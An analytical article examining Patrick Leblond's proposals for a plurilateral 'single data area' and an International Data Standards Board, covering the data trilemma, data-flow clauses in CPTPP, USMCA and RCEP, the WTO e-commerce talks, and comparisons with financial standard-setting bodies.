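# Patrick Leblond's proposals for an international data governance body

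## What problem does Leblond want an international data body to solve?

Patrick Leblond, a Canadian political economist, has argued since 2019 that a group of like-minded countries should agree on common data standards and then let all kinds of data move freely among themselves. He calls this group a "single data area". An International Data Standards Board (IDSB), modelled on the bodies that set international rules for banks, securities markets and accounting, would write the standards and check that members apply them. The proposal belongs to the field of data governance, which covers the laws, standards and institutions that determine how people and organisations may collect, use, store and share data, and move it across borders.

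Data became a trade issue because so much ordinary business depends on sending it abroad. A company that keeps its payroll on a foreign cloud server or coordinates suppliers in several countries constantly sends data across borders, and much of that data concerns identifiable people. Governments restrict such transfers to protect privacy, keep records within reach of regulators, guard national security or help domestic technology firms. Some attach conditions to transfers, while others impose data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. Each government may have a good reason for its own rule, but firms still face inconsistent rules across countries.

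Leblond holds a chair in business and public policy at the University of Ottawa. The Canada School of Public Service introduced him at a 2020 panel as an expert in global economic governance and regional economic integration, and as a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. His main co-author on data is Susan Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University and also a CIGI senior fellow.

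Aaronson and Leblond (2018) began their argument in a journal article, *Another Digital Divide*. They proposed the single data area in September 2019 in CIGI Papers No. 226, which Aaronson's university reissued as *A Plurilateral “Single Data Area” Is the Solution to Canada’s Data Trilemma* (Aaronson and Leblond 2020). In October 2019, Leblond's CIGI Papers No. 227 examined how two trade agreements constrain Canadian data regulation. He worked out the board's design in a chapter of *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*, a 2021 book from CEPR, a European network of economists. He returned to the subject in CIGI essays in 2023 and 2024. In August 2025 he put the idea to the Canadian government in a submission with Mark Camilleri, *Toward a Balanced and Inclusive Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (Leblond and Camilleri 2025). Camilleri is president of the Canada EU Trade and Investment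 Association, and Leblond sits on its advisory board.

### Three data realms

The 2018 article by Aaronson and Leblond starts from the economies of scale and scope that data brings. Having more data, and more kinds of it, makes the next digital service cheaper or better to produce. According to the article, the United States, the European Union and China have each used domestic and foreign policy to capture those gains, and in doing so have created three "data realms", large jurisdictions with their own approaches to governing data. All other countries are rule takers. "Digital divide" usually means the gap between people with and without internet access, but Aaronson and Leblond applied it to the gap between the jurisdictions that write the rules for data and the countries that have to accept them.

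In *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy*, Shaffer also describes distinct American, European and Chinese models competing in trade negotiations.

In 2018, Leblond and Aaronson still hoped that the World Trade Organization (WTO) could bridge the American, European and Chinese data realms. They thought the split might weaken the WTO's ability to govern trade in data, but that it also put pressure on the three to find common ground through WTO mechanisms and might give members a reason to write new rules. An early test came in April 2019, when all three submitted proposals to the WTO's talks on electronic commerce. Leblond's chapter for CEPR places them on a spectrum from independent national data protection to free cross-border flow. China was near the first end, the United States was near the second, and the EU was in between, mostly because it wanted no limits on its ability to protect personal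 data. By September 2019, Leblond and Aaronson were recommending that a smaller group work outside trade agreements.

### The data trilemma

Their case for the smaller group rests on what they call the data trilemma. It holds that a country can have any two of these at once, but not all three:

- data that flows freely across borders;
- a high level of trust in the data environment among individuals, consumers, businesses and governments;
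- national data protection laws that are distinct from those of other countries.

Suppose Canada lets firms reuse personal data only with the person's explicit consent, and a neighbouring country has no such rule. Canada can block data transfers to that country or attach conditions to them, which keeps its own law and its citizens' trust intact but gives up the free flow of data. If Canada instead lets the data go freely, firms can reuse it in the neighbouring country without consent, or press Canada to relax its law to match. Either way, people have less reason to trust what happens to their data. The two countries could also apply the same rule, which would remove the reason to restrict transfers, but they would no longer have distinct laws.

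Leblond describes two ways to reach that last outcome. A country can adopt another jurisdiction's standards, which is roughly what rule takers already do, or it can develop and enforce common standards with other governments. He wants governments to do the second, through the board.

Leblond credits the form of the argument to the economist Dirk Schoenmaker, whose financial trilemma (2013) states that financial stability, financial integration and national financial policies cannot all hold at the same time. In the data version, trust replaces stability, free data flow replaces integration, and national data law replaces national financial policy. The data version is harder to check because a loss of trust in data may never produce an event that anyone can date, whereas financial instability leads to bank failures and frozen markets.

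Leblond's wording of the third element also varies. The 2019 paper refers to "a national data protection regime", and the 2021 chapter to laws *distinct* from those of other countries. In the 2025 submission, Leblond and Camilleri restate it as "strong national data protection laws". Taken literally, the 2025 wording would rule out Leblond's own solution, since members of a single data area would have all three of strong laws, high trust and free flow. The conflict comes from differences between national laws, so the 2021 wording states his argument best.

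### Why Canada feels it

Canada is a clear example of the trilemma. Its small population can generate only a limited amount of the high-quality data that a data-driven economy needs, so Aaronson and Leblond conclude that it has to let data cross its borders. It also needs people, firms and public bodies to trust the system, because otherwise they will hold back from taking part. If it needs both, it has to give up a distinct national regime. The 2019 paper therefore recommends building common standards with the EU, Japan and the United States, which it names as Canada's main economic partners.

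Canada's trading partners place conflicting demands on its data rules. Canada has signed trade agreements with the United States and Mexico (CUSMA) and with a group of Pacific countries (CPTPP) that limit, in principle, its freedom to require data localisation or to demand consent before data leaves the country. But it also depends on an "adequacy" decision from the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, this decision lets Canadian firms receive personal data from Europe without additional safeguards.

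The EU grants the status at its discretion. Leblond and Camilleri call its future uncertain because the federal government has repeatedly failed to modernise Canadian privacy law. Without the status, Canadian firms would have to pay for other compliance mechanisms or risk losing access to European markets, and this would affect smaller firms most.

Keeping data in Canada would not be enough to establish trust either. Geist (2026), writing about the government's plan for a sovereign cloud, calls localisation an incomplete solution while Canadian privacy law has gaps and foreign governments have legal authority over the companies that run the servers.

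### Does adequacy break the trilemma?

Adequacy appears to be a counterexample. Canada has its own privacy law, European personal data flows to Canadian firms, and the EU, which treats privacy as a fundamental right, trusts Canadian protection enough to allow it. This arrangement has at least some of all three elements. The OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) defines adequacy as one jurisdiction's unilateral recognition that another's regime meets a certain level of protection. The level of protection has to be similar, but the laws can differ. Adequacy is also used outside Europe. Colombia's regulator, for example, has recognised the United States as adequate.

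Leblond could reasonably reply that adequacy is a mild form of adopting someone else's standards, which his chapter already lists as one way out of the trilemma. Canada may write its law in its own words, but it keeps its adequacy status only as long as the EU finds that law good enough. Canada has failed to update its law, and the free flow of data with Europe is now in doubt, which lends some support to this reply.

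But the reply changes the claim. If moderate convergence allows a good deal of free flow, then the three elements trade off by degrees, and "only two of three" is too strong. Leblond's description of the single data area weakens the claim further. In the chapter, "common (or equivalent)" regulations and standards would protect data equally well everywhere in the area. Equivalent laws can differ in their wording, regulators and penalties, so countries in the area could keep much of their national distinctness. The trilemma would then rule out only free flow and high trust between countries with unequal levels of protection, which is much easier to believe than the original claim but also much less surprising.

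Someone still has to decide whether two jurisdictions' laws are equivalent. Under adequacy, each jurisdiction makes its own judgement about every other, so ten jurisdictions that all wanted to exchange data would need ninety one-way decisions. Adequacy also covers only personal data, while the single data area would cover non-personal data too. For these reasons, a shared body that made one judgement for everybody could be worth having even if the trilemma is only a tendency.

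### Trust, measured or assumed

Diplomats call the goal of combining openness with protection "data free flow with trust". Japan's prime minister Abe Shinzo introduced the phrase at Davos in 2019, and the G20 and then the G7 adopted it. Leblond uses it to describe what he wants the single data area to achieve. The phrase covers two corners of the trilemma but omits the third, national data laws, which may be part of its appeal to governments that don't want to give up their own.

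The meaning of "data free flow with trust" is still vague. ITIF's *How the G7 Can Use “Data Free Flow With Trust”* (2023), from an American technology think tank, said that leading digital countries still could not show what the phrase means in practice. This is partly because trust covers several concerns, and a law that reassures a patient about her medical records may do nothing for a defence ministry. CITP's *Can trade policy enable data free flow with trust*, from a British trade research centre, notes that intellectual property, competition policy and national security all affect trust in different ways, and that countries regulate for it differently.

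When Leblond sets out the trilemma in the CEPR chapter, he writes that strong national laws "should lead to high trust levels". This expectation is reasonable, but he does not measure trust.

The OECD and WTO economists did try to put a number on it. They sorted national rules on data transfers into four types: no rules at all; open safeguards, which largely leave firms to decide how to protect the data they send abroad; pre-authorised safeguards, such as adequacy decisions and approved contract clauses; and case-by-case approval by the authorities. They then fed a business questionnaire and a statistical estimate of trade costs into a model of the world economy, which simulates how production and trade adjust when costs or demand change. In the model, stricter transfer rules raise the cost of exporting. Safeguards make customers willing to pay more, and this is the form trust takes. The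 OECD/WTO results for four hypothetical worlds, in per cent, are these:

| Scenario | Trade costs | Willingness to pay | Global exports | Global GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries drop their rules on data flows | −2.31 | −3.35 | −2.12 | −0.91 |
| Countries with no rules, or with case-by-case approval, move to safeguards | −1.54 | +1.50 | +3.60 | +1.77 |
| Geopolitical blocs restrict data flows to each other | +1.40 | −0.79 | −1.76 | −0.94 |
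| All countries require case-by-case approval | +6.90 | −3.46 | −8.45 | −4.53 |

The OECD concludes that more global solutions balancing free flow with trust are likely to serve countries best at every level of development. This appears to support Leblond, and the first row resembles his warning about free flow without protection, though that row's result depends heavily on the trust estimate. In that scenario, lower trade costs alone would raise global GDP by 1.28 per cent, but the loss of trust turns that gain into a 0.91 per cent fall. If the effects scale roughly in proportion, a trust effect a little over 40 per cent smaller would eliminate the fall.

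The trust estimate is based on what businesses suppose their customers feel. The economists assumed that safeguards increase demand, and took the size of the increase from an online questionnaire that 85 firms completed in May and June 2022. On average, the firms guessed that open safeguards would add 9.5 per cent to their data management costs and 13.5 per cent to their sales. For pre-authorised safeguards, the guesses were nearly 11 and 12.5 per cent. About a third of the firms said they did not know. Twenty-five of the 85 were in Japan, and three-quarters were larger firms. In its note on method, the OECD describes the answers as initial information for deeper analysis and explains that the team chose to survey firms and not consumers.

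Even with a perfect measure of trust, the study would not settle the trilemma, because it does not compare common standards with distinct ones. In the second scenario, which produces the gains, countries adopt some kind of safeguards but keep their separate laws. The modellers assumed that free flow, trust and national differences could coexist in this scenario. The trade-restrictiveness index behind the cost estimates also gives open and pre-authorised safeguards the same score, so the estimates do not capture friction between, for example, a European-style regime and a more permissive one.

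The bloc scenario has a similar gap because it divides countries by their voting at the United Nations into a Western bloc, an Eastern bloc and the non-aligned. Europe and North America both fall in the Western bloc, so the 0.94 per cent loss does not capture the effect of the split between the American and European data realms, the split that troubles Canada most. Europe and North America already have safeguards, and their own trade costs do not change in the second scenario. High-income economies gain only about 0.5 per cent of GDP in that scenario, largely through spillovers from reforms in poorer countries.

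## Why does he think trade agreements, the WTO and the OECD cannot solve it?

Governments already write rules on cross-border data into trade agreements. In September 2025, 74 of the 477 agreements in the University of Lucerne's database on digital trade had provisions on data flows and 44 had rules on data localisation, according to Maciel (2026) in *Data and Digital Trade Law*. Leblond expects little from such rules because of their exceptions, as he explains in the 2021 CEPR chapter *Governing cross-border data flows beyond trade agreements to support digital trade*.

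A typical agreement requires its members to let data flow but allows them to restrict it for a "legitimate public policy objective". No international standard defines which objectives or restrictions are legitimate. If one government challenges another's data law, a few people on a dispute panel have to decide with very little guidance. Governments know this, so they may prefer not to bring a challenge.

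Leblond thinks relying on trade agreements can end badly in two ways. If nobody brings a case, or if panels defer to governments, each country can restrict data as it likes, and digital trade suffers. If panels strike down national laws, data can flow across borders, but people lose protections they had voted for and may also lose trust in the data economy and stop supporting the trade agreement. Each outcome gives up one of the three goals in the data trilemma.

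### The clauses in three agreements

Leblond compares the CPTPP, Canada's Pacific trade agreement, with two agreements that borrowed from it. These are CUSMA, usually called the USMCA in the literature, and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a 2020 Asia-Pacific agreement whose largest member is China.

| | CPTPP | USMCA | RCEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers | Members must allow them for business, personal data included (Art. 14.11) | Members may not prohibit or restrict them for business, personal data included (Art. 19.11) | Members may not prevent them for business; no mention of personal data (Art. 12.15) |
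| Data localisation | Members may not demand it as a condition of doing business (Art. 14.13) | Same ban (Art. 19.12) | Same ban (Art. 12.14) |
| Public policy exception | Covers both rules, if the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism and restricts no more than its aim requires | Covers transfers, on similar conditions, but not localisation | Covers both rules, and the government imposing the measure decides whether it is necessary |
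| Disputes | A panel rules | A panel rules | Ministers discuss the matter but cannot impose a decision |

RCEP is the weakest of the three. Its members cannot dispute a measure that another member considers necessary for its essential security. Leblond calls the provisions meaningless for freeing data flows and presumes that China wanted them that way, though he has no direct evidence of who asked for the wording.

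The USMCA is the strictest of the trade agreements, especially in limiting data localisation requirements. In *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*, Leblond (2021) worries that Canada would technically have to let a private company store data critical to Canada's national security in the United States, where American authorities could access it.

This example is probably overstated. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) points out that American trade agreements since 2003 have let each government judge its own essential security interests. The USMCA also exempts information that governments hold, which protects Canadian rules requiring public bodies to keep personal information in Canada.

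### A Canadian test case

In April 2019, Canada's privacy commissioner proposed requiring companies to get people's consent before moving their personal data abroad. Leblond asks whether the USMCA would allow such a rule for data going to the United States.

Because the rule restricts transfers, Canada would have to rely on the exception, and a panel would have to decide whether the rule restricts them more than protecting privacy requires. Article 19.8, on personal information, gives some guidance but does not set a test. In it, the agreement's members "recognize the importance" of keeping restrictions "necessary and proportionate to the risks presented".

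The United States could argue, as the Canadian law professor Michael Geist has, that Canadian privacy law has long relied on accountability, meaning that a company that sends data abroad stays responsible for it. If accountability protects people well enough, a consent rule goes further than necessary. Canada could reply that a person, not a company, should decide whether her data comes within reach of foreign law. Both positions are reasonable, and the panel would have no basis in the treaty for choosing between them.

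Leblond's Cambridge and CEPR chapters, both from 2021, differ on how much trade agreements constrain governments. In the Cambridge chapter, he concludes that Canada's commitments could negate its future data protection policies. In the CEPR chapter, he argues that trade agreements are unlikely to stop governments from restricting data. The two claims are compatible if he means that nobody knows how a panel would rule. But that claim is hard to refute, since a strict ruling, a lenient ruling and no ruling would each seem to fit it.

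The consent rule never went before a panel. In June 2019, after the federal government published its Digital Charter, the commissioner reframed the consultation and put less emphasis on prior consent.

### Would anyone sue?

Leblond predicted that governments would avoid litigation because they might not want to set a precedent in which three panellists decide what national data regulation is acceptable. He cited trade in goods, where seven decades passed before a panel ruled on the national security exception.

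The record so far supports his view. In late 2023, Leblond asked in *After USTR's move, global governance of digital trade is fraught with unknowns* why no government had yet launched a dispute under a binding digital trade provision, even though digital fragmentation was increasing.

The lack of disputes may have other explanations, though. Some governments may write their laws to fit the clauses, or settle complaints in private. Others never accepted a binding clause. Of Maciel's examples of strict localisation, Russia belongs to none of the three agreements, and China belongs only to RCEP and can rely on its exception. Nobody has tested the clauses in a dispute, but they may still have affected the countries they bind.

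### The comparison with finance

Trade in financial services has the same kind of open-ended exception. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO's treaty on services, contains a "prudential carve-out" but does not define "prudential". The carve-out lets governments restrict financial trade to protect investors and depositors, keep institutions sound or preserve the stability of the financial system.

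Leblond argues that finance has internationally agreed standards against which to judge a national measure, such as those from the Basel Committee on bank supervision. Canada's trade agreement with the EU explicitly uses such standards as a benchmark for deciding whether a discriminatory financial measure is reasonable. Data has no comparable standards for a trade agreement to refer to, which is the main reason he wants a board to write them.

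*Argentina – Financial Services*, a WTO case about the carve-out that Leblond discusses in a footnote, complicates the comparison. The panel declined to assess Argentina's reasons against international standards, observing that GATS does not use bodies like the Basel Committee to identify prudential measures. Leblond concedes that there is "no guarantee" a panel would base its decision on data standards even if they existed.

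His case can still hold, because treaty drafters can fix the problem by specifying which standards panels should use, as Canada and the EU did. But governments would have to write the board's standards into their trade agreements as well as set up the board.

Leblond could answer that the single data area would not depend on trade panels, because its members could restrict data flows to a country that failed to apply the standards. He also wants data left out of trade rules, as the WTO covers trade in financial services but not flows of capital. Yet he would leave the WTO in charge of core principles such as non-discrimination, so a country outside the area could complain that the area's members discriminated against its firms. The panel might then take as little notice of the board's standards as the Argentina panel took of Basel's.

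### Why the OECD guidelines don't fill the gap

The OECD's Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data are close to an international standard. The CPTPP says only that members "should take into account" the principles of relevant international bodies. The USMCA names the OECD guidelines and a privacy framework from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that is modelled on them. But it also uses "should", and Leblond doubts that naming these documents adds any constraint.

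Changing "should" to "shall" would not solve much either. Leblond considers the USMCA's nine "key principles" for privacy law closer to themes or general categories. His criticism looks right in the case of the Canadian consent rule. Canada could cite "choice" to defend the rule, and the United States could cite "accountability", which is also on the list, to oppose it.

The OECD guidelines also cover only personal data. Leblond expects his single data area to go "much further" than the guidelines or Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty.

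These are good reasons to think that the existing guidelines are too weak, but not that the OECD could never write stronger ones. Aaronson and Leblond concluded in 2019 that existing international organisations lacked the expertise to set data standards, but the proposals they reviewed would have given the job to the WTO or the International Monetary Fund. Ruling out the OECD, which has since taken up work on data free flow with trust, required a separate argument.

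### What happened at the WTO

At a WTO conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017, some 75 members announced that they would work towards negotiations on electronic commerce. These talks became known as the Joint Statement Initiative (JSI). The proposals that China, the EU and the United States submitted in April 2019 show how far apart they were:

- China wanted "more exploratory discussions" before the talks took up data flows, and said that flows should be secure and comply with each member's laws.
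- The EU proposed a ban on restricting data flows, with what amounted to a full exception for privacy and personal data.
- The United States proposed the USMCA's rules, including its test of whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate.

When a draft leaked in February 2021, China had still proposed no language on data flows or localisation, but it had proposed a wider security exception. The GATS exception applies only in certain situations, such as military supply, nuclear materials and war or another international emergency, and China's draft removed all of these limits. Leblond thought RCEP was a good guide to what China would accept, and predicted that any final agreement would reflect the "lowest common denominator". He thought such an agreement would not give businesses a predictable regulatory environment.

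On 25 October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for proposals on data flows, data localisation and source code. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said it wanted to leave policy space for domestic debates about regulation. Leblond called it ironic that the withdrawal made a deal more likely, since it removed the deadlock between Washington and Beijing. He expected such a deal to do no more for digital trade than RCEP's chapter had.

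He also thought the single area he proposed would become more feasible if the United States used its new policy space to adopt rules close to those of Canada, the EU, Japan and other partners. At a minimum, he wrote, this required the Democrats to gain ground in Congress and keep the White House in 2024, but they lost the White House.

The talks produced a settled text in July 2024, but its sponsors could not get the consensus needed to add it to the WTO's agreements, despite formal requests in February and December 2025. On 28 March 2026, at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, they decided to go ahead without consensus. The full text, in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), has no article requiring members to allow data transfers or banning localisation.

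On data, the agreement does the following:

- It requires each member to have a legal framework for protecting personal data, which may be a patchwork of sectoral laws (Article 16).
- It says that members "should" take international principles into account and encourage ways of making their regimes compatible (Article 16).
- It protects privacy rules on data transfers from challenge, provided that the country's law offers some generally available way to transfer the data (Article 25).
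- It mentions that later negotiations may return to outstanding issues (Article 35).

The agreement is not yet in force. It needs 45 acceptances, and the EU's counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. The sponsors aim for mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). Switzerland opened a consultation on the agreement in October 2026 that runs until late January 2027. According to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026), 67 members are participating.

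The United States is not one of them, although the first Trump administration pressed for the talks in 2017 (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026). By July 2026, the United States had joined Brazil, India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status at the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements, as the Trade β Blog reported in *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status* (2026).

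### How good was the forecast?

Leblond was right to expect little from the negotiations on data. He predicted weak clauses, and the negotiators ended up with none.

Leblond was less accurate about how this would happen. He expected China to dilute the text, as he presumed it had done in RCEP. Maciel attributes the omission to disagreement among the participants and singles out the American withdrawal. The agreement also leaves out China's wider security exception, and Article 23 applies the existing WTO exceptions instead. It is stronger than RCEP in one respect, because members can bring disputes under it, with arbitration in place of the WTO's paralysed appeals body.

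His prediction that the agreement would fail to make electronic commerce more predictable was too sweeping. The text supports electronic signatures, contracts and invoices, and it bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that the WTO's general moratorium on such duties, which members had renewed since 1998, has lapsed, so the ban matters more now. The joint press release *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with Interim Arrangements* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) cites WTO and OECD research that estimates the trade forgone without the agreement at about $159 billion a year. The sponsors had every reason to quote this estimate, but electronic signatures and paperless customs forms matter to trade even if the agreement does not cover data flows.

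Leblond's Cambridge chapter recommended taking data regulation out of the WTO talks so that negotiators could concentrate on trade in digital goods and services. They did roughly that, but nobody created the separate data regime he wanted alongside it. The negotiated text at least leaves room for one, since Article 16 lists "broader international frameworks" among the ways to make privacy regimes compatible.

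### Too strict, or flexible enough?

In a paper published in May 2026 by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach think the real danger is strict enforcement. They argue that almost any condition on data transfers breaks the rule in the USMCA model, so a government has to defend its law under an exception copied from WTO law. Governments have failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions. Rangel and colleagues think most bans on data localisation would forbid even Sweden's mild law, which requires companies to keep a copy of their accounting data in the country but lets them store other copies anywhere.

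The 46 of 48 figure comes from WTO disputes, not from cases about digital trade clauses. Governments also tend to bring cases they expect to win, so the laws that reach a panel are probably harder to defend than average. Maciel agrees that the success rate is low but gives a different reason. Rangel and colleagues stress the test of whether a measure is more restrictive than necessary. Maciel writes that governments often pass that test and then fail the tests for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. If she is right, a consent rule that treated Canadian and foreign companies alike would have a fair chance of surviving a challenge.

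Leblond's co-author Aaronson took nearly the opposite view. In *Americans Benefit From WTO Rules Governing the Free Flow of Data* (2024), a reply to an article by Wallach and Rangel, she criticised the American withdrawal. She argued that every trade agreement has exceptions that let governments protect privacy and security, so the United States could already regulate at home while it negotiated abroad. She also defended the WTO as the place where some 90 governments were negotiating rules on data, although in 2019 she and Leblond had wanted to handle data outside trade agreements. She doesn't explain there how a panel would apply the exceptions, which is what worries Leblond.

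Three sets of specialists have read much the same wording. One concluded that it constrains governments, another that it doesn't, and the third that nobody can tell. This disagreement supports Leblond's claim about uncertainty better than the absence of disputes does.

Governments can also reduce uncertainty without common standards. The EU's 2022 agreement with New Zealand lets each side adopt whatever privacy safeguards "it deems appropriate", which leaves a panel little to second-guess, but neither side can be sure personal data will keep flowing. The United States has recently kept its freedom to regulate in another way, through agreements that require Malaysia and Cambodia to allow data transfers but place no matching obligation on the United States. Governments need something like Leblond's board only if they want to regulate data and also give each other a dependable promise of free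 flow.

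## How would his International Data Standards Board work, and who would join?

In the 2021 CEPR chapter, Leblond designs the board as an informal network of national regulators, with no founding treaty. He would keep "organisation" out of its name because the word has caused confusion about the legal status of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which is also an informal network.

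The board's members would be data protection authorities or their equivalents, with a supranational authority representing the EU. A country without such an authority would have to create one, with money and technical help from the board. The members would agree on standards for personal and non-personal data, from consent and collection to storage, analysis and disposal.

Two committees would run the board:

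- The Presidents' Committee would bring together the heads of the national authorities at least once a year. It would set priorities, admit and sanction members, fix their contributions and appoint the Executive Committee.
- The Executive Committee would write the standards. Seats would depend on the size of members' digital markets, with a balance among regions.

Sub-committees would handle subjects such as privacy, audits and new technologies. National authorities would lend them experts, so the permanent secretariat could stay small. The board would publish draft standards for comment and consult outside groups, though Leblond has not settled how to organise them. He considers sorting them by what they do with data, by economic sector, or into associations of consumers, workers and businesses, and expects a mix of these to work best.

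### What would happen to a member that broke the rules?

Suppose a member adopts the board's standard on health data, but its regulator never checks whether companies follow it. The board would report the failure in one of its regular country assessments, which anyone could read. Foreign hospitals and companies might then hesitate to send patient data there. If the country did nothing, it could receive a public warning.

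The next step would be to suspend the country from the board's work, the single data area, or both. The suspension could apply to health data alone, so the country's manufacturers could still exchange engineering data with the rest of the area. The other members could restrict transfers of health data to the country until it fixed the problem. If it never did, they could exclude it from the board and the area altogether.

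Partial suspension is useful because members are more likely to use a penalty that doesn't cut off all their data trade with a partner. It would be harder to apply to mixed data, such as an insurer's files containing medical, payment and location records.

The board could not legally block a data transfer. Each government would have to do that under its own law, and its existing trade commitments would still apply. If the suspended member were the United States, for example, Canada would have to rely on CUSMA's public policy exception to block transfers to it.

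### What Leblond borrows from finance

Leblond combines features of three financial standard-setting bodies. The figures in this table are the ones he gave in 2021.

| Body | How it works | What he borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee (banking, 1974) | Central bankers and supervisors from the G20, Hong Kong and Singapore agree on standards by consensus. The standards have no legal force. | An informal network, consensus, and working groups staffed by national regulators |
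| IOSCO (securities markets, 1983) | Regulators from 130 jurisdictions belong. A board of 34, based on market size, sets standards. | A Presidents' Committee, seats based on market size, formal sanctions and information-sharing |
| IASB (accounting, 2001) | A private body of experts publishes drafts for comment. Of 166 countries analysed, 144 require its standards for all or most listed companies and financial institutions. | Public consultation on drafts, regional balance and independence from governments |

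Leblond draws on the legal scholar Chris Brummer to explain why regulators follow non-binding rules. Regulators want to remain part of the group, and public criticism can make a country look like a risky place to do business.

IOSCO also shows how a voluntary arrangement can become nearly compulsory. In 2002 it adopted a memorandum under which securities regulators help one another investigate misconduct. Applicants had to show that their national laws allowed them to share the necessary information, so some countries changed their laws to qualify. In 2010 IOSCO decided to put members that had not applied by 2013 on a watch list, and it later offered them technical and political support. Eventually it made signing a condition of membership. Members that had not signed lost their votes, their right to nominate candidates for leadership posts and their committee seats.

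This is Leblond's best evidence that regulators can change national law without a treaty. But the memorandum covered cooperation between regulators who already wanted one another's help in catching fraud, and it did not require a country to open its market to foreign firms.

### Fay's Digital Stability Board

Robert Fay, also of CIGI, drew on the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2019 newspaper article, republished by the Global Solutions Initiative, he compared the large technology companies with the banks of the 1990s and 2000s. Regulators had largely left the banks alone, believing that self-interest and reputation would restrain them. Fay thought governments were making the same mistake with data and artificial intelligence, and that the damage could be worse because these technologies reach into every part of life.

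After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate financial authorities and standard-setters. Fay wanted a Digital Stability Board with a similar mandate from world leaders. He developed the idea in a 2021 policy brief for the Global Solutions Initiative, in which the board would cover data, AI and digital platforms, including competition, disinformation and election integrity.

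An annual plenary would set the board's objectives after discussions with governments, regulators, standard-setters, civil society and the platforms. The board's working groups would coordinate standards and monitor how countries apply them. The board would also assess risks, test new kinds of regulation and pass its findings to bodies such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund. It would review both countries and platforms, and would need access to the platforms' data and algorithms to do so.

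Fay argued that existing institutions were fully occupied and that even together they did not cover this range of issues. He pointed to the FSB as proof that a body without a treaty could succeed. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, had been a "talk shop" that countries could ignore. In his account, the FSB then carried out a vast reform of financial regulation against powerful opposition.

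Leblond replied to the 2019 version. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a small staff, mostly on loan, and mainly coordinates the work of others. Reporting to G20 leaders gives it authority but limits its independence. He prefers the bodies that write the standards because specialists run them at some distance from politicians and can respond faster when markets change.

Leblond's choice makes sense for a single data area, since countries need to agree on rules before they can promise free data flow to those that follow them. Fay would let national rules vary with values and cultures, and he does not propose free flow as a reward for compliance. CIGI also published Michel Girard's 2022 proposal for a task force to write standards for a "single data zone".

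The two boards are largely compatible. Finance has both the FSB and the standard-setters it coordinates, and Fay proposed in a 2021 brief to start with a working group that would write common standards. Leblond and Fay disagree more about political backing. Fay reasonably argues that technical expertise was not enough in finance. The Basel Committee had existed for 34 years when the 2008 crisis came, and the G20 backed the reforms that followed. But a G20 mandate for data would require the United States, the EU and China to agree, and their differences weakened the WTO talks. Leblond's board could start with fewer countries.

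### How far does the comparison with finance hold?

Leblond ends the chapter by arguing that since many countries have agreed on financial standards, there is "no reason why the same could not be achieved for data". But his board would need to achieve more than the financial bodies have, because membership would come with a promise of open borders for data.

Common financial standards mostly make national rules more alike. A bank that meets the Basel standards generally still needs permission to open a branch abroad. Accounting comes closer to what Leblond wants. In 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided that foreign companies using the IASB's standards could sell shares in the United States without reconciling their accounts to American rules. It kept those rules for American companies. The common standards made it easier for foreign companies to sell shares there,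 but only because the SEC separately decided to accept them.

Members of the single data area would make that decision in advance for every country in good standing. This would make the board's standards more valuable than the Basel standards, and late or partial compliance more serious.

Countries often adopt international banking standards late. In January 2023, the Basel Committee's members were supposed to start applying the last part of the Basel III reforms, which they had agreed in 2017. In 2025, Britain postponed its version to January 2027, and the EU put off the rules on banks' trading risks to the same date. Both were concerned about what the United States would do, and it still had no final version at the end of the year. Banking regulators can tolerate such delays because their banks do not automatically lose access to foreign markets. If a member of the data area were four years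 late with a privacy standard, the others would have to suspend that member or accept that their citizens' data had less protection there.

The board's members would also have different powers from banking supervisors, who write standards for banks they already supervise. Data protection authorities deal with personal data, but Leblond's proposed area would also cover non-personal data, such as readings from factory machines. The EU's Data Act, which covers data from connected devices, left each member state to choose the authorities that enforce it. Even for personal data, the European Commission makes the EU's adequacy decisions, and privacy regulators only advise.

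Leblond's phrase "or their equivalent" allows other regulators to take part. A country could also give one authority wider powers, and would have to if it had no suitable regulator. In many countries this would require legislation, so the board would still be subject to national politics over data regulation, even though it could avoid a treaty.

### Who would write the standards?

Any country willing to adopt and enforce the standards could join the board. Poorer members would get help, and each member would have one vote. These features respond to a criticism by Brummer, which Leblond reports in a footnote. Brummer describes many financial standard-setters as exclusive clubs, traditionally of regulators from wealthy countries, that export their rules to everyone else.

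Seats on the board's Executive Committee would be weighted by market size, but each member with a seat would have an equal vote. If the board had 40 members and 12 of these seats, for example, 12 members would each have one vote on a new standard. The other 28 could vote in the Presidents' Committee on who gets a seat, but they would have no vote in the committee that writes the standard. Leblond says the board would treat members equally despite the weighting, but this is only partly true, because countries with small digital markets, the rule takers he set out to help, would be the most likely to lack a seat.

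Leblond also wants the board to decide by consensus. If it requires strict consensus, a single member can block a standard or even its own suspension, and the number of votes hardly matters. If it allows a vote when consensus fails, a government may have to accept foreign data under a standard it opposed. The Basel Committee can work by consensus partly because a member that dislikes a standard can apply it late or incompletely. Members of Leblond's board would have more to lose, so they would have more reason to use a veto. That could produce the same "lowest common denominator" that he expected from the WTO.

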